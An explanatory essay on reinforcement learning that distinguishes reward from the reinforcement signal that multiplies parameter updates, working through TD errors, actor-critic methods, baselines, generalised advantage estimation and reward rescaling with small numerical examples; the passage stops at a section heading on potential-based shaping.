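# Which quantity drives learning: reward, temporal-difference error, advantage or normalised return

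## Reward and reinforcement as two different quantities

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical scores for its actions. It grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering theory of control. Researchers now use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots, and neuroscientists use its equations to describe how animals learn from food and drink rewards.

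Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the reward to compute a second number, such as the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and this number sets the size and sign of the change in the learner. A learner can therefore receive a large reward and not change at all, or receive a negative reward and become more likely to repeat the action. Introductions usually describe reinforcement learning as learning from reward, which is accurate about the task but imprecise about how the learner changes.

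### The vocabulary, on a drive home

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's main textbook, has an everyday example that helps explain most of the terms. A driver leaves the office and expects the trip home to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, the driver sees that it is raining and expects to need another 35. The highway drive goes well, and at the exit, 20 minutes after leaving the office, the driver expects another 15. Then a slow truck holds the driver up on a narrow road. The driver reaches the home street 40 minutes after leaving the office and the front door after 43.

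A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as exiting the highway. An *action* is a choice made there. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. After each action comes a *reward* R, always a single number. This driver wants to be home soon, so let the reward for each leg be minus the minutes it took. The *return* G is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

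G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 shrink later rewards. On the drive, γ is 1, so the return from the office is −43.

The *value* V(s) is the return expected from state s under the current policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A learner seldom knows the true values and works with estimates, such as the driver's guesses of −30 at the office and −35 at the car.

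The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, compares one such estimate with the next:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

Here S is the state the learner has just left, and S′ is the state it has reached. The error is positive when things turn out better than the estimate for S implied.

| Leg of the drive | Reward | Value estimate before | Value estimate after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to car, in the rain | −5 | −30 | −35 | −10 |
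| Car to highway exit | −15 | −35 | −15 | +5 |
| Exit to the road behind the truck | −10 | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Behind the truck to the home street | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| Home street to front door | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Sutton and Barto count the minutes as positive because their driver only predicts the travel time, but they note that the sign flips for a driver who wants to shorten it. With minutes counted as negative, the highway leg has the lowest reward of the drive and the only positive TD error. The last leg takes three minutes, exactly as the driver expected, so its TD error is zero.

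The two remaining terms concern choices. A *baseline* b(s) is a reference level that an algorithm subtracts from the return before it updates the policy. It may differ from state to state but must not depend on the action. The *advantage* measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that at some junction the highway takes 30 minutes on average and the back road 40, and that the driver picks each half the time. With a reward of −1 per minute, the value of the junction is −35, the advantage of the highway is +5 and that of the back road is −5. Both routes have negative returns, but only the back road is worse than the driver's average. The state's value is a natural choice of baseline.

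### The general form of an update

Whatever a learner has learned sits in its parameters: the entries of a table, or the weights of a neural network. Write θ for all of them together. Most of the algorithms that matter here change θ in the same way:

new θ = old θ + α × m × d

The step size α is a small positive constant. The direction d is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it sets how much each parameter changes relative to the others. The multiplier m is a single number whose sign determines whether the parameters move along d or in the opposite direction, and whose size helps determine how far they move.

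When the learner keeps a table of values, d selects the entry for the state the learner has just left and m is the TD error δ, so V(S) changes by αδ. With α = 0.5, the highway leg raises the estimate for "at the car, in the rain" from −35 to −32.5.

When the learner adjusts its policy directly, d is the gradient ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of action a in state s. The following methods all use this formula for d but multiply it by different quantities. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the whole return G. Subtracting a baseline makes the multiplier G − b(s). Replacing G with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state avoids waiting for the full return. If the baseline is the present state's value, the multiplier is then δ, and the algorithm becomes a one-step *actor-critic*, in which the actor learns the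 policy and the critic learns values.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list six quantities that can scale a policy-gradient update: the total reward of the whole episode, the reward that follows the action, that same reward minus a baseline, the action's value Q, its advantage, and the TD error. If the true values are used, all six give the same update on average, which is the gradient of expected total reward. They differ in how much individual updates vary around that average. Schulman and colleagues prefer the advantage because it gives almost the lowest possible variance, and because the update then makes an action more probable exactly when the action is better than the policy's average. The learner doesn't know the true advantage, so it has to use an estimate.

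So a designer who has settled on an objective still has at least six multipliers to choose from.

### Reward signals and reinforcement signals

Sutton and Barto call m the *reinforcement signal*. In the psychology and neuroscience chapters of their textbook, they distinguish it from the *reward signal*, which together with the environment defines the problem the learner has to solve. The reinforcement signal directs the changes that an algorithm makes in the learner. They define it as "a number that multiplies" a vector, possibly along with some constants, to determine a parameter update. The two signals are the same number in some algorithms, but they differ in most of those in the book.

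Reward and reinforcement are also computed in different places. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside an animal's body, because the learner must not be able to change it at will. The learning algorithm computes the reinforcement signal, partly from estimates that the learner has built up.

Reward is only one part of the TD error, R + γV(S′) − V(S). Sutton and Barto call R the primary reinforcement contribution and the rest, γV(S′) − V(S), the conditioned reinforcement contribution, after the psychologists' term for the power that a bell acquires by predicting food. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The reward is therefore zero for nearly the whole game, but the TD error is not, because a good move leads to a position with a higher estimated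 value, and the learner can adjust at once.

It is just as common for reward to arrive without reinforcement. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, describes how learning from prediction errors improves the value estimates until all the errors are zero. In a noisy world, individual errors persist and only their average reaches zero, but the learner still receives the full reward while the reinforcement signal averages zero.

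This is consistent with what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. The hypothesis concerns how to specify a task. It ranks policies by expected return but contains no learning rule, so it leaves the choice of multiplier open. One could even pursue its objective without a multiplier, by trying policies at random and keeping whichever scored best.

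Psychologists drew an earlier, different distinction between reward and reinforcement. In everyday speech a reward is something pleasant, but behaviour scientists often use the word for any event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, which makes "reward" a synonym of "reinforcement". Mixing the two senses can lead people to assume that reinforcement always works through pleasure. In a 1989 article, *Reward or reinforcement: what's the difference?*, Norman White used "reinforcement" for the capacity of certain stimuli to strengthen learned links between a stimulus and a response, and "reward" for their capacity to make an animal approach them. The neuroscience review *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024) adopts a proposal that further divides reward into the experience of pleasure or disgust, associative learning, and motivation.

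White defines reward as an effect on what an animal does when it encounters the sugar. Sutton and Barto define it as a number in the specification of a task, and say explicitly that it is not the sugar or any other object or event in the world. The two accounts are much more similar on reinforcement, which both treat as the process that changes the learner. Sutton and Barto also point out that reinforcement need not evaluate behaviour. In a Pavlovian experiment, for example, the dog learns even though the food comes whatever the dog does.

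The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had earlier used "negative reinforcement" for the removal of something unpleasant, which makes the preceding behaviour more frequent. A negative reinforcement signal in Sutton and Barto's sense has nearly the opposite effect, making an action less probable.

### Three questions inside "what drives learning"

"What drives learning?" can mean which number multiplies the update, what function the average update climbs (the *implied objective*), or where the information about the task came from. People easily mix these up because "reward" is a fair answer to all three in the simplest algorithms.

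If turning at the junction takes one minute either way, the immediate reward is −1 for both routes. The driver is new in town and has borrowed value estimates from a colleague who has driven both roads for years. These are −29 at the start of the highway, −39 at the start of the back road and −35 at the junction. The driver picks each route half the time and learns by the actor-critic rule, with no discounting. The TD error is −1 − 29 + 35 = +5 after choosing the highway and −1 − 39 + 35 = −5 after choosing the back road.

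The TD error is therefore the multiplier, not the objective. The two errors average to zero over the driver's choices, and after any change of habit they would average to zero again once the estimate for the junction had adjusted, so the TD error cannot be the quantity that learning raises.

To find the objective, suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the highway. At even odds, the direction d is +½ after a highway trip and −½ after a back-road trip. Multiplying d by 5 in the first case and by −5 in the second gives 2.5 both times, so each update moves the parameter by α × 2.5 towards the highway. The slope of the expected return at even odds is also 2.5, so the average update increases expected return, which here means shorter trips home.

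The information about which road is faster came entirely from the borrowed estimates, which are based on the colleague's past evenings. The reward at the junction is the same for both roads, so it provides no such information.

If the multiplier is the immediate reward of −1, the two updates cancel on average, so the driver has no tendency to learn which road is better. If it is the full return, read off a clock at the front door, the update is α × −15 after a highway trip and α × +20 after a back-road trip, which again averages α × 2.5. The objective has not changed, but the information now comes from the driver's own trips. Every evening on the faster road pushes the driver away from it, and only the average over many evenings favours it.

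Now suppose that the colleague always drove at noon, and that the highway jams at six. The rule and the multipliers of +5 and −5 are unchanged, but the average update now favours the road that is slower at six, because it increases the return of somebody who drives at noon.

Designers sometimes accept a gap of this kind on purpose. Schulman and colleagues aim to maximise total undiscounted reward, but they include a discount in the multiplier because it makes the updates less noisy, although it also adds some bias. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, remarks that researchers generally leave the discount out when they evaluate a trained agent. They therefore evaluate the agent on a different quantity from the one they used to train it.

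The three questions call for different evidence. In a computer program, anyone with the code or a complete published formula can look up the multiplier. In an animal, researchers have to record signals in the brain or interfere with them, as they have done with dopamine. Sutton and Barto warn that the signals related to reward tend to be highly correlated with one another, which makes it hard to tell which one an electrode has picked up. Behaviour alone is weak evidence about the multiplier. At the junction, for example, the TD error and the full return produce the same average change, so an observer would need to see single updates to tell them apart.

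A learning rule's implied objective is the function whose gradient equals the rule's average update. For some rules no such function exists, and it is misleading to say that they maximise anything. The objective stated at the top of a paper does little to settle what the implied objective is, because it records an intention, and the average update of the rule given later may not be its gradient. The implied objective is also a property of the updates, and whether a trained system comes to pursue it is a separate question. Some writers on AI safety deny that it does, under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target".

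Experiments can test where the information came from. The cleanest kind keeps the update rule fixed, makes the reward random or wrong, and measures how much the learner still improves. If the altered reward carries no information about the task, any improvement must come from another source, such as borrowed value estimates or abilities the learner had before training.

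## What the equations say about learning from temporal-difference errors

The simplest algorithm that learns from TD errors is TD(0), which predicts returns and makes no choices. The learner follows a fixed policy and keeps a table with one value estimate per state. Whenever it leaves a state S for S′, it changes the entry for S, with the TD error as the multiplier:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

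The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. Reward appears only as the first term in the bracket, and the other two terms come from the learner's own table.

### A chain with one reward

In an example task with two states, A and B, every pass starts in A, moves to B without reward, and then ends with a reward of 1. There is no discounting, the step size is 0.5, and the value estimates for both states start at 0. The end of a pass has a value of 0 by definition, because no reward can follow it.

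| Pass | TD error on leaving A | V(A) afterwards | TD error on leaving B | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.688 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.989 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the first pass, only the estimate for B changes. On the second, the error on leaving A is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(A) rises to 0.25 although no reward arrives on that step. The increase comes from the estimate for B, which the learner raised after the first pass. V(A) would have risen to 0.25 even if the second pass had stopped on arrival at B, before the final reward.

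Sutton and Barto retell a similar result that Ivan Pavlov described. Pavlov's assistant first taught a dog that a metronome predicted food, then repeatedly showed it a black square followed by the metronome and no food. After ten such trials the dog salivated at the square.

The V(S′) term is needed to explain this. The older Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning compares the reward on a whole trial with the expected reward. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, point out that it gives a negative error here, because the metronome predicts food that never comes. In TD(0), the square corresponds to A and the metronome to B. The effect doesn't last if the food never returns. Likewise, without the final reward in the chain, V(B) would halve on every pass and V(A) would eventually fall too.

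The lower rows of the table show that learning nearly stops even though the reward continues. On pass ten the reward is still 1, but the error is 0.002 and V(B) moves by 0.001. In the limit, the values stop changing. If the update used the reward in place of the error, V(B) would grow by 0.5 on every pass and V(A) would never change.

If the reward drops to 0.5 after the estimates have settled, the error on leaving B is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a positive reward lowers the estimate. Psychologists call a related effect blocking. If a bell already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that comes on with it. Daw and Tobler attribute this to the absence of a prediction error, though they add that other explanations are possible.

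In longer tasks, the temporal-difference error appears first at the reward and then, as learning continues, at progressively earlier steps. Jensen shows this with a simulated learner that crosses a grid to reach a goal worth +50. Neuroscientists have compared this shift with recordings of dopamine neurons.

### Eligibility traces

TD(0) carries a change back only one state per pass, so in a chain of ten states the first estimate would not change until the tenth pass. An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a second list of numbers, one for each parameter, that records which parameters contributed to recent value estimates. When values are stored in a table, the trace for a state goes up by 1 at each visit, and all traces are multiplied by γλ at each step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The learner then changes every estimate by α × δ × its trace.

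With λ = 1, both eligibility traces in the two-state chain are 1 when the reward arrives on the first pass, so the error of 1 raises both estimates to 0.5. With λ = 0.5, V(A) rises only to 0.25. With λ = 0, the method called TD(0), only the estimate for the latest state changes.

A trace changes which parameters move, and by how much relative to one another, but the multiplier is still δ. Sutton and Barto describe the trace as marking parameters that are eligible for change when a "reinforcing event" occurs, and in their account these events are the TD errors. At λ = 1 the method behaves like learning from full returns. On a 19-state random walk, they found that intermediate values of λ gave the most accurate predictions. Generalised advantage estimation uses similar decaying weights to combine TD errors into a multiplier for policy updates.

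### Q-learning and the actor-critic

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 for tasks with choices. The learner keeps an estimate for each action a in each state:

Q(S, a) ← Q(S, a) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The multiplier is again a TD error with reward as its first term. The rule does not adjust a policy directly. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random, so a reward can affect behaviour only by first changing the table.

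In the one-step actor-critic, the TD error δ from TD(0) changes two sets of parameters:

Critic: V(S) ← V(S) + α₁δ

Actor: θ ← θ + α₂δ ∇ log π(a|S)

The reward appears only in δ. If δ is zero, neither the critic nor the actor changes, whatever the reward was. Even when the reward is zero, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action if V(S′) is higher than V(S). For tasks that never end, Sutton and Barto's version also subtracts a running average of past rewards from R, which is close to what researchers now call reward centering.

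### Why the TD error is not a loss

The errors in the chain shrink to zero, as if the learner were minimising them. Jensen derives the TD rule as gradient descent on the squared difference between V(S) and its target, R + γV(S′). This derivation is a useful shorthand, but it treats the target as a constant, although V(S′) is one of the learner's own estimates and changes when the parameters change.

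The parameter change that reduces δ² fastest is proportional to

δ × [∇V(S) − γ∇V(S′)]

TD learning keeps the first term in the bracket and drops the second, so Sutton and Barto call it a *semi-gradient* method. When the learner leaves A on the second pass with an error of 0.5, TD(0) raises V(A) by 0.25. The full gradient, which includes the second term, would also lower V(B) by 0.25, even though nothing at B has turned out worse than predicted.

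*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) states the shorthand more carefully: each TD step reduces a squared error measured against a frozen copy of the estimates, and the learner then updates the copy, so the loss changes with each step. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) says more bluntly that TD learning minimises "no explicit objective function".

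The chain shows that TD(0) has no implied objective in the strict sense, because its updates do not follow the gradient of any function. The update to V(A) is proportional to V(B) − V(A), and the update to V(B) is proportional to 1 − V(B). Raising V(B) therefore changes the update to V(A), but raising V(A) does not change the update to V(B). If the updates followed the gradient of one smooth function, these two effects would be equal, because the order of partial differentiation would not matter. Liu and Olshevsky (2020) state the general version of this argument in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*.

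They also explain why TD(0) works anyway when the learner evaluates the policy it is following, with a discount below 1 and estimates that are linear in the parameters. They construct a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is where TD(0) settles. The average TD update does not follow this function's direction of steepest descent, but up to a constant factor it makes the same progress towards the lowest point as the true gradient would. The function explains convergence well, but it measures distance from the final estimates, so a designer could not have chosen it as a goal without already knowing them.

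One could instead use a proper loss, the squared TD error, and minimise it with the full gradient. Sutton and Barto show that this can give the wrong values by adding a third state to the example. Half the passes now go from A to B and end with a reward of 1, and the other half go from A to C and end with 0. The true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. TD(0) finds them, but minimising the squared TD error gives ¾ for B and ¼ for C.

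With the true values, the error is +½ or −½ on leaving A and zero on the next step, so the average squared error is ⅛. With the wrong values, every error is +¼ or −¼, so the average squared error is only 1/16. The loss penalises errors that no learner could have predicted, and the only way to reduce them is to move the estimates for B and C towards each other.

In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed a better target, the square of each state's average TD error. This average is the *Bellman error*. At the true values, the errors of +½ and −½ on leaving A average to zero, so the true values now score best. Baird's method, the *residual gradient*, follows the full gradient of the squared Bellman error.

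This gradient multiplies two averages over the next state, and estimating such a product without bias takes two independent samples, a difficulty known as the *double-sampling problem*. The same problem arises in estimating the square of the average error at A, which is zero. One visit gives an error of +½ or −½, and its square is ¼ either way. Multiplying the errors from two separate visits gives +¼ half the time and −¼ the other half, which correctly averages to zero. A simulator can go back to A and draw a second next state, but a robot or an animal gets only one. *A new Gradient TD Algorithm with only One Step-size* (2023) notes that a single sample is enough only in deterministic environments, and its method draws pairs of transitions from different episodes to keep them independent.

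Sutton and Barto don't think the Bellman error is worth minimising, even with two samples. They report that the residual gradient is much slower in practice than semi-gradient methods. It can still settle on ¾ and ¼ when the learner can't tell two different starting states apart. Their main objection is that two processes can produce statistically identical observations and rewards but have Bellman errors that are smallest at different estimates. In such cases no amount of experience could identify the minimum.

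Semi-gradient methods can diverge with some nonlinear approximators, or when the learner evaluates one policy using data from another. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that they converge less robustly than true gradient methods but generally perform well, especially with neural networks.

### Whether reward still drives everything

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that reward drives learning. On this view, reward is the only part of the TD error that comes from outside the learner, and the rest comes from estimates the learner built from earlier rewards. Reward also determines the values those estimates settle on, so the TD error would be only a way of calculating how reward should change them.

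The chain supports much of this. If the final reward were 0, every error would be 0 and the estimates would never change. If both estimates started at 10 instead of 0, they would still converge to 1. The errors within a pass also add up to the return minus the estimate for A at the start of that pass. On the third pass, for example, the errors of 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1 − 0.25. Sutton and Barto derive this identity for any episode during which the estimates stay fixed, with later errors discounted like later rewards.

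TD(0) provably converges to the true values from any starting point if the values are stored in a table, the policy is fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably. Q-learning provably converges to the values of the best possible policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Under these conditions, I think reward, together with the policy and the environment, determines the values that the learner ends up with.

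Even there, the environment supplies the next state as well as the reward. Suppose that after the estimates have settled, A starts to lead straight to the end of the chain. The error on leaving A is then 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This error comes from the change in destination, since leaving A still gives a reward of 0 and leaving B would still give a reward of 1.

The same rewards can also lead to different estimates, depending on how the multiplier uses them. Sutton and Barto describe eight recorded episodes. One goes from A to B and ends without any reward. The other seven start in B; six end with a reward of 1 and one with 0. A learner that averages full returns gives A a value of 0, because the only return from A was 0. TD(0), run over the same episodes until its estimates settle, gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B and six of the eight episodes through B ended with a reward of 1. If the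 next state depends only on the present one, ¾ is likely to be the better prediction.

Changing one term in the TD error can also change how a learner behaves. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but replaces the maximum in the TD error with the estimate for the action the learner actually takes next. Sutton and Barto ran both on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff gave −100, with a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which ran along the cliff edge, and its random moves sometimes sent it over. Sarsa learned a longer, safer route and collected more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stopped, both methods would eventually prefer the same route.

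Learning also depends on exploration. Jensen's simulated learner always takes the action that looks best, so its estimates end up good near its usual path and poor for distant states that it rarely or never visits. Rewards in states it never visits can't correct its estimates.

When a function with limited capacity replaces the table, the estimates converge to a different point. For linear estimates in a continuing task, the squared error where TD(0) converges can at worst be 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. However, Sutton and Barto stress that TD methods often learn faster because their updates vary less.

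### Errors that the critic introduces

An actor learns from whatever errors the critic produces, including those that the rewards don't justify. The simplest cause of such errors is delay. For example, a learner in state A can either go on to B, which later leads to a reward of 1, or quit at once for a reward of 0.6. The critic's estimates start at 0, and its step size is 0.5.

Suppose the learner quits on the first pass. The error is 0.6, so quitting becomes more likely, and V(A) rises to 0.3. On the second pass it goes on to B. V(B) is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the actor becomes less likely to go on to B, which is the better choice. By the end of that pass V(B) has risen to 0.5 and V(A) has fallen to 0.15, so the next move to B would give an error of +0.35 and make that choice more likely. This helps only if the actor still tries B, and an actor that learns much faster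 than its critic may have almost stopped doing so.

An eligibility trace for the actor would help here, because the error of 1 at the end of the second pass would also apply to the choice made in A. With λ = 1, the two errors sum to +0.7.

Q-learning can go wrong in a similar way without a separate actor, because the maximum in its error tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. In an example that Sutton and Barto adapt from Hado van Hasselt, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. The second action is worse on average, but some of the estimates that follow it will be positive by luck. Because Q-learning uses the highest of these, it at first strongly prefers the wrong action. Even late in training, it takes that action about 5% more often than it should at the settings they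 used. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, using one to choose the best next action and the other to value it, which seems to remove the harm in this example.

More experience fixes a delay, but it can't fix a critic's inability to represent the difference between two states. Suppose the actor can move from state A to B or C. Moving to B gives no reward, but the next step gives 1. Moving to C gives 0.1, and the next step gives nothing. The critic can't distinguish B from C, so it has a single estimate for both. If the actor picks each half the time, the shared estimate settles at 0.5 and V(A) at 0.55. The error is then 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 after choosing B, and 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.55 = +0.05 after choosing C.

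The actor therefore shifts towards C. As it does, the shared estimate falls equally for both states, so C keeps its advantage of 0.1. The learner ends up earning 0.1 per pass when it could have earned 1, even though every reward it received was correct, it visited every state many times, and the critic's errors averaged zero for each of its estimates.

Sutton and Barto trace this kind of bias to bootstrapping, which means updating from the estimated value of the next state. A critic used only as a baseline does not cause it. If the multiplier were the full return minus the same V(A) of 0.55, it would be +0.45 after choosing B and −0.45 after choosing C, and the actor would learn to choose B.

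## Baselines, advantages and the reward changes that learning ignores

The proof that a baseline cannot bias the actor takes only one line, but it starts from the derivation of REINFORCE. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out this policy-learning rule for networks of units that produce random outputs and all receive the same score. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In this report's notation, the factor is the step size α, the offset reinforcement is the multiplier m, the eligibility is the direction d, and the offset is the baseline. Confusingly, Williams used "reinforcement signal" for the reward before any offset.

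### Why a baseline drops out

Take a task with a single choice. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over the actions, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters θ. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

A learner can't compute this sum directly, because it finds out the reward only for the action it takes. An identity from calculus, ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), turns it into something the learner can sample:

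∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

The gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy parameters θ is the average of r(a) ∇ log π(a) over the learner's own choices. A learner that acts, multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(a) and adds a small multiple of the result to θ therefore increases expected reward on average.

In a task with several steps, the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ, so the learner doesn't need a model of the environment.

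Now subtract a baseline b from the reward. The average of the subtracted part is

Σ π(a) b ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so changing θ can't alter their sum. The proof moves the baseline b outside the sum, so b must not depend on the action, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Schulman and colleagues show that b may depend on the state and on anything that happened earlier in the episode.

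A baseline that depends on the action can harm learning. If it always equals the reward just received, for instance, every multiplier is zero and the learner never changes. In language-model training, the baseline is often the average score of several answers to one prompt. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving an answer's own score out of that average keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

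Williams proved the result for any baseline that meets this condition. If all parameters share one step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward. If the step sizes differ, the average update still never points in a direction that reduces expected reward. Williams also acknowledged that the theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, although researchers generally believed that a running average of past rewards worked better than no baseline.

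### Two levers that pay 10 and 11

Suppose a learner chooses between a left lever that always gives a reward of 10 and a right lever that always gives 11. It keeps a number called a *logit* for each lever, and a *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The learner starts out equally likely to pull either lever. After a left pull, the direction d for the left logit is 1 minus the probability of pulling left, which is +½; after a right pull, it is −½. The table leaves out the step size.

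| Baseline | Change in left logit after pulling left | Change in left logit after pulling right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | −5.5 | −0.25 |
| 10.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 20 | −5 | +4.5 | −0.25 |

The average change is the same in all three rows, as the proof requires, and it moves the learner away from the left lever, which is the worse one. The single updates are very different. Without a baseline, pulling the left lever makes the learner more likely to pull it again. The learner comes to prefer the right lever only because a right pull has a slightly larger effect in the other direction. With a baseline of 10.5, the same left pull with the same reward of 10 makes the learner less likely to repeat it. With a baseline of 20, pulling either lever makes the learner less likely to repeat that choice.

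So whether a reward of 10 reinforces the action depends on a number the designer chose, which has no effect on the objective. The baseline of 10.5 is the value of the state, and the multipliers it produces, −0.5 and +0.5, are the two advantages.

The baseline greatly affects the speed of learning. Without one, individual updates have a standard deviation of 5.25 around an average of −0.25. If the action probabilities stayed fixed, it would take 441 pulls for the standard error to shrink to the size of that average. A baseline of 10.5 reduces this to one pull.

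### Generalised advantage estimation

In longer tasks the learner has to estimate advantages, and it can use the full return minus V(S), which is noisy, or a single TD error, which inherits the critic's mistakes. Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, combines the two. It relies on the way TD errors add up. Write S₀ for the state where the learner acts and δ₀ for the TD error of that step. Then

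δ₀ + γδ₁ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V(S₂) − V(S₀)

The estimate V(S₁) has cancelled. Adding up k errors in this way gives k actual rewards, then one value estimate, minus V(S₀). Every k therefore gives a different estimate of the same advantage. Schulman and colleagues average all of them with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, and the sum simplifies to

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

This equals the single TD error at λ = 0 and the full discounted return minus V(S₀) at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

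In the earlier example, the critic assigns a value of 0.5 to the state after either action, although B gives a reward of 1 a step later and C gives 0.1 at once. The TD errors for the choice are −0.05 for B and +0.05 for C. One step later, they are 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 after B and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after C. GAE combines these errors into multipliers of −0.05 + 0.5λ for B and +0.05 − 0.5λ for C, so any λ above 0.1 makes the actor favour B. At λ = 0.95 the multipliers are +0.425 and −0.425, close to the ±0.45 that the full return would give.

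Setting γ or λ below 1 shrinks the weight of later TD errors. A γ below 1 biases the advantage estimate even if the critic is perfect, because it discounts real long-term consequences, whereas a λ below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. This is probably why Schulman and colleagues, who used GAE to train simulated robots to run and to stand up from the floor, found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

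### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding 100 to both levers' payments has the same effect as using a baseline of −100. The average update doesn't change, but individual updates become much noisier. If the learner multiplies by true advantages, individual updates don't change either, because the value of the state also rises by 100.

This carries over to longer tasks if every episode has the same number of steps. It also holds in discounted tasks that never end, where adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every value.

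Adding a constant to every reward can change what is learned when the learner's actions affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the reward on the drive home rises by 2, from −1 to +1 per minute. The 30-minute highway now returns 30 and the 40-minute back road returns 40. If the driver chooses each road half the time, the highway's advantage changes from +5 to −5, so the driver learns to take the slower road. Without discounting, a bonus of 100 for reaching the front door would leave the advantages unchanged, because the driver receives it exactly once on either road.

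Adding a positive constant to the reward at each step favours longer episodes, and adding a negative one favours shorter episodes. In a game where the character can die, a designer may well want to give a small reward for each step survived, but the constant is then part of the task.

### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best, but it multiplies the gradient by that number. Under plain gradient ascent, multiplying rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as using a step size ten times as large, which can be enough to ruin training.

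Adam, an optimiser commonly used for neural networks, removes most of this effect. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) describes how Adam keeps, for each parameter, a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. Adam then moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. If all gradients become ten times larger, the numerator and denominator do too, and the step stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023), citing Adam's inventors Kingma and Ba, states that this holds for any positive factor that stays constant throughout training. The result is exact only if ε, a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero, is zero.

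In practice ε isn't zero, so small rewards can still slow learning. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), with ε = 0.001, losses above about 1 all led to updates of roughly the same size, but smaller losses led to smaller updates. When plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, the agent performed about as badly as random play at every learning rate tested. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why normalised updates help. As a policy becomes less random, the size of its gradient grows without limit, so a plain gradient method would have to keep shrinking its steps, while Adam adjusts automatically.

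Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, noise included, so the baseline also affects the average step size, which Williams's theorem doesn't cover. Without a baseline, the changes to the left lever's logit average −0.25 but have a root mean square of about 5.26, so Adam's average step is about 5% of the learning rate. With a baseline of 10.5, every change is −0.25 and the step is the full learning rate. The baseline therefore makes the average movement roughly twenty times faster while the levers remain about equally likely.

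Scale also matters when the objective contains anything besides reward, such as a bonus for keeping the policy random. With this bonus, the best policy for the two levers is a softmax of their rewards. If the bonus has a weight of 1, payments of 10 and 11 make the right lever's probability 73%, and doubling them to 20 and 22 raises it to 88%. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies what an observer could infer about rewards from such policies. Two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible next states while keeping its average the same, or by both, so rescaling rewards generally changes the policy.

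### Potential-based shaping

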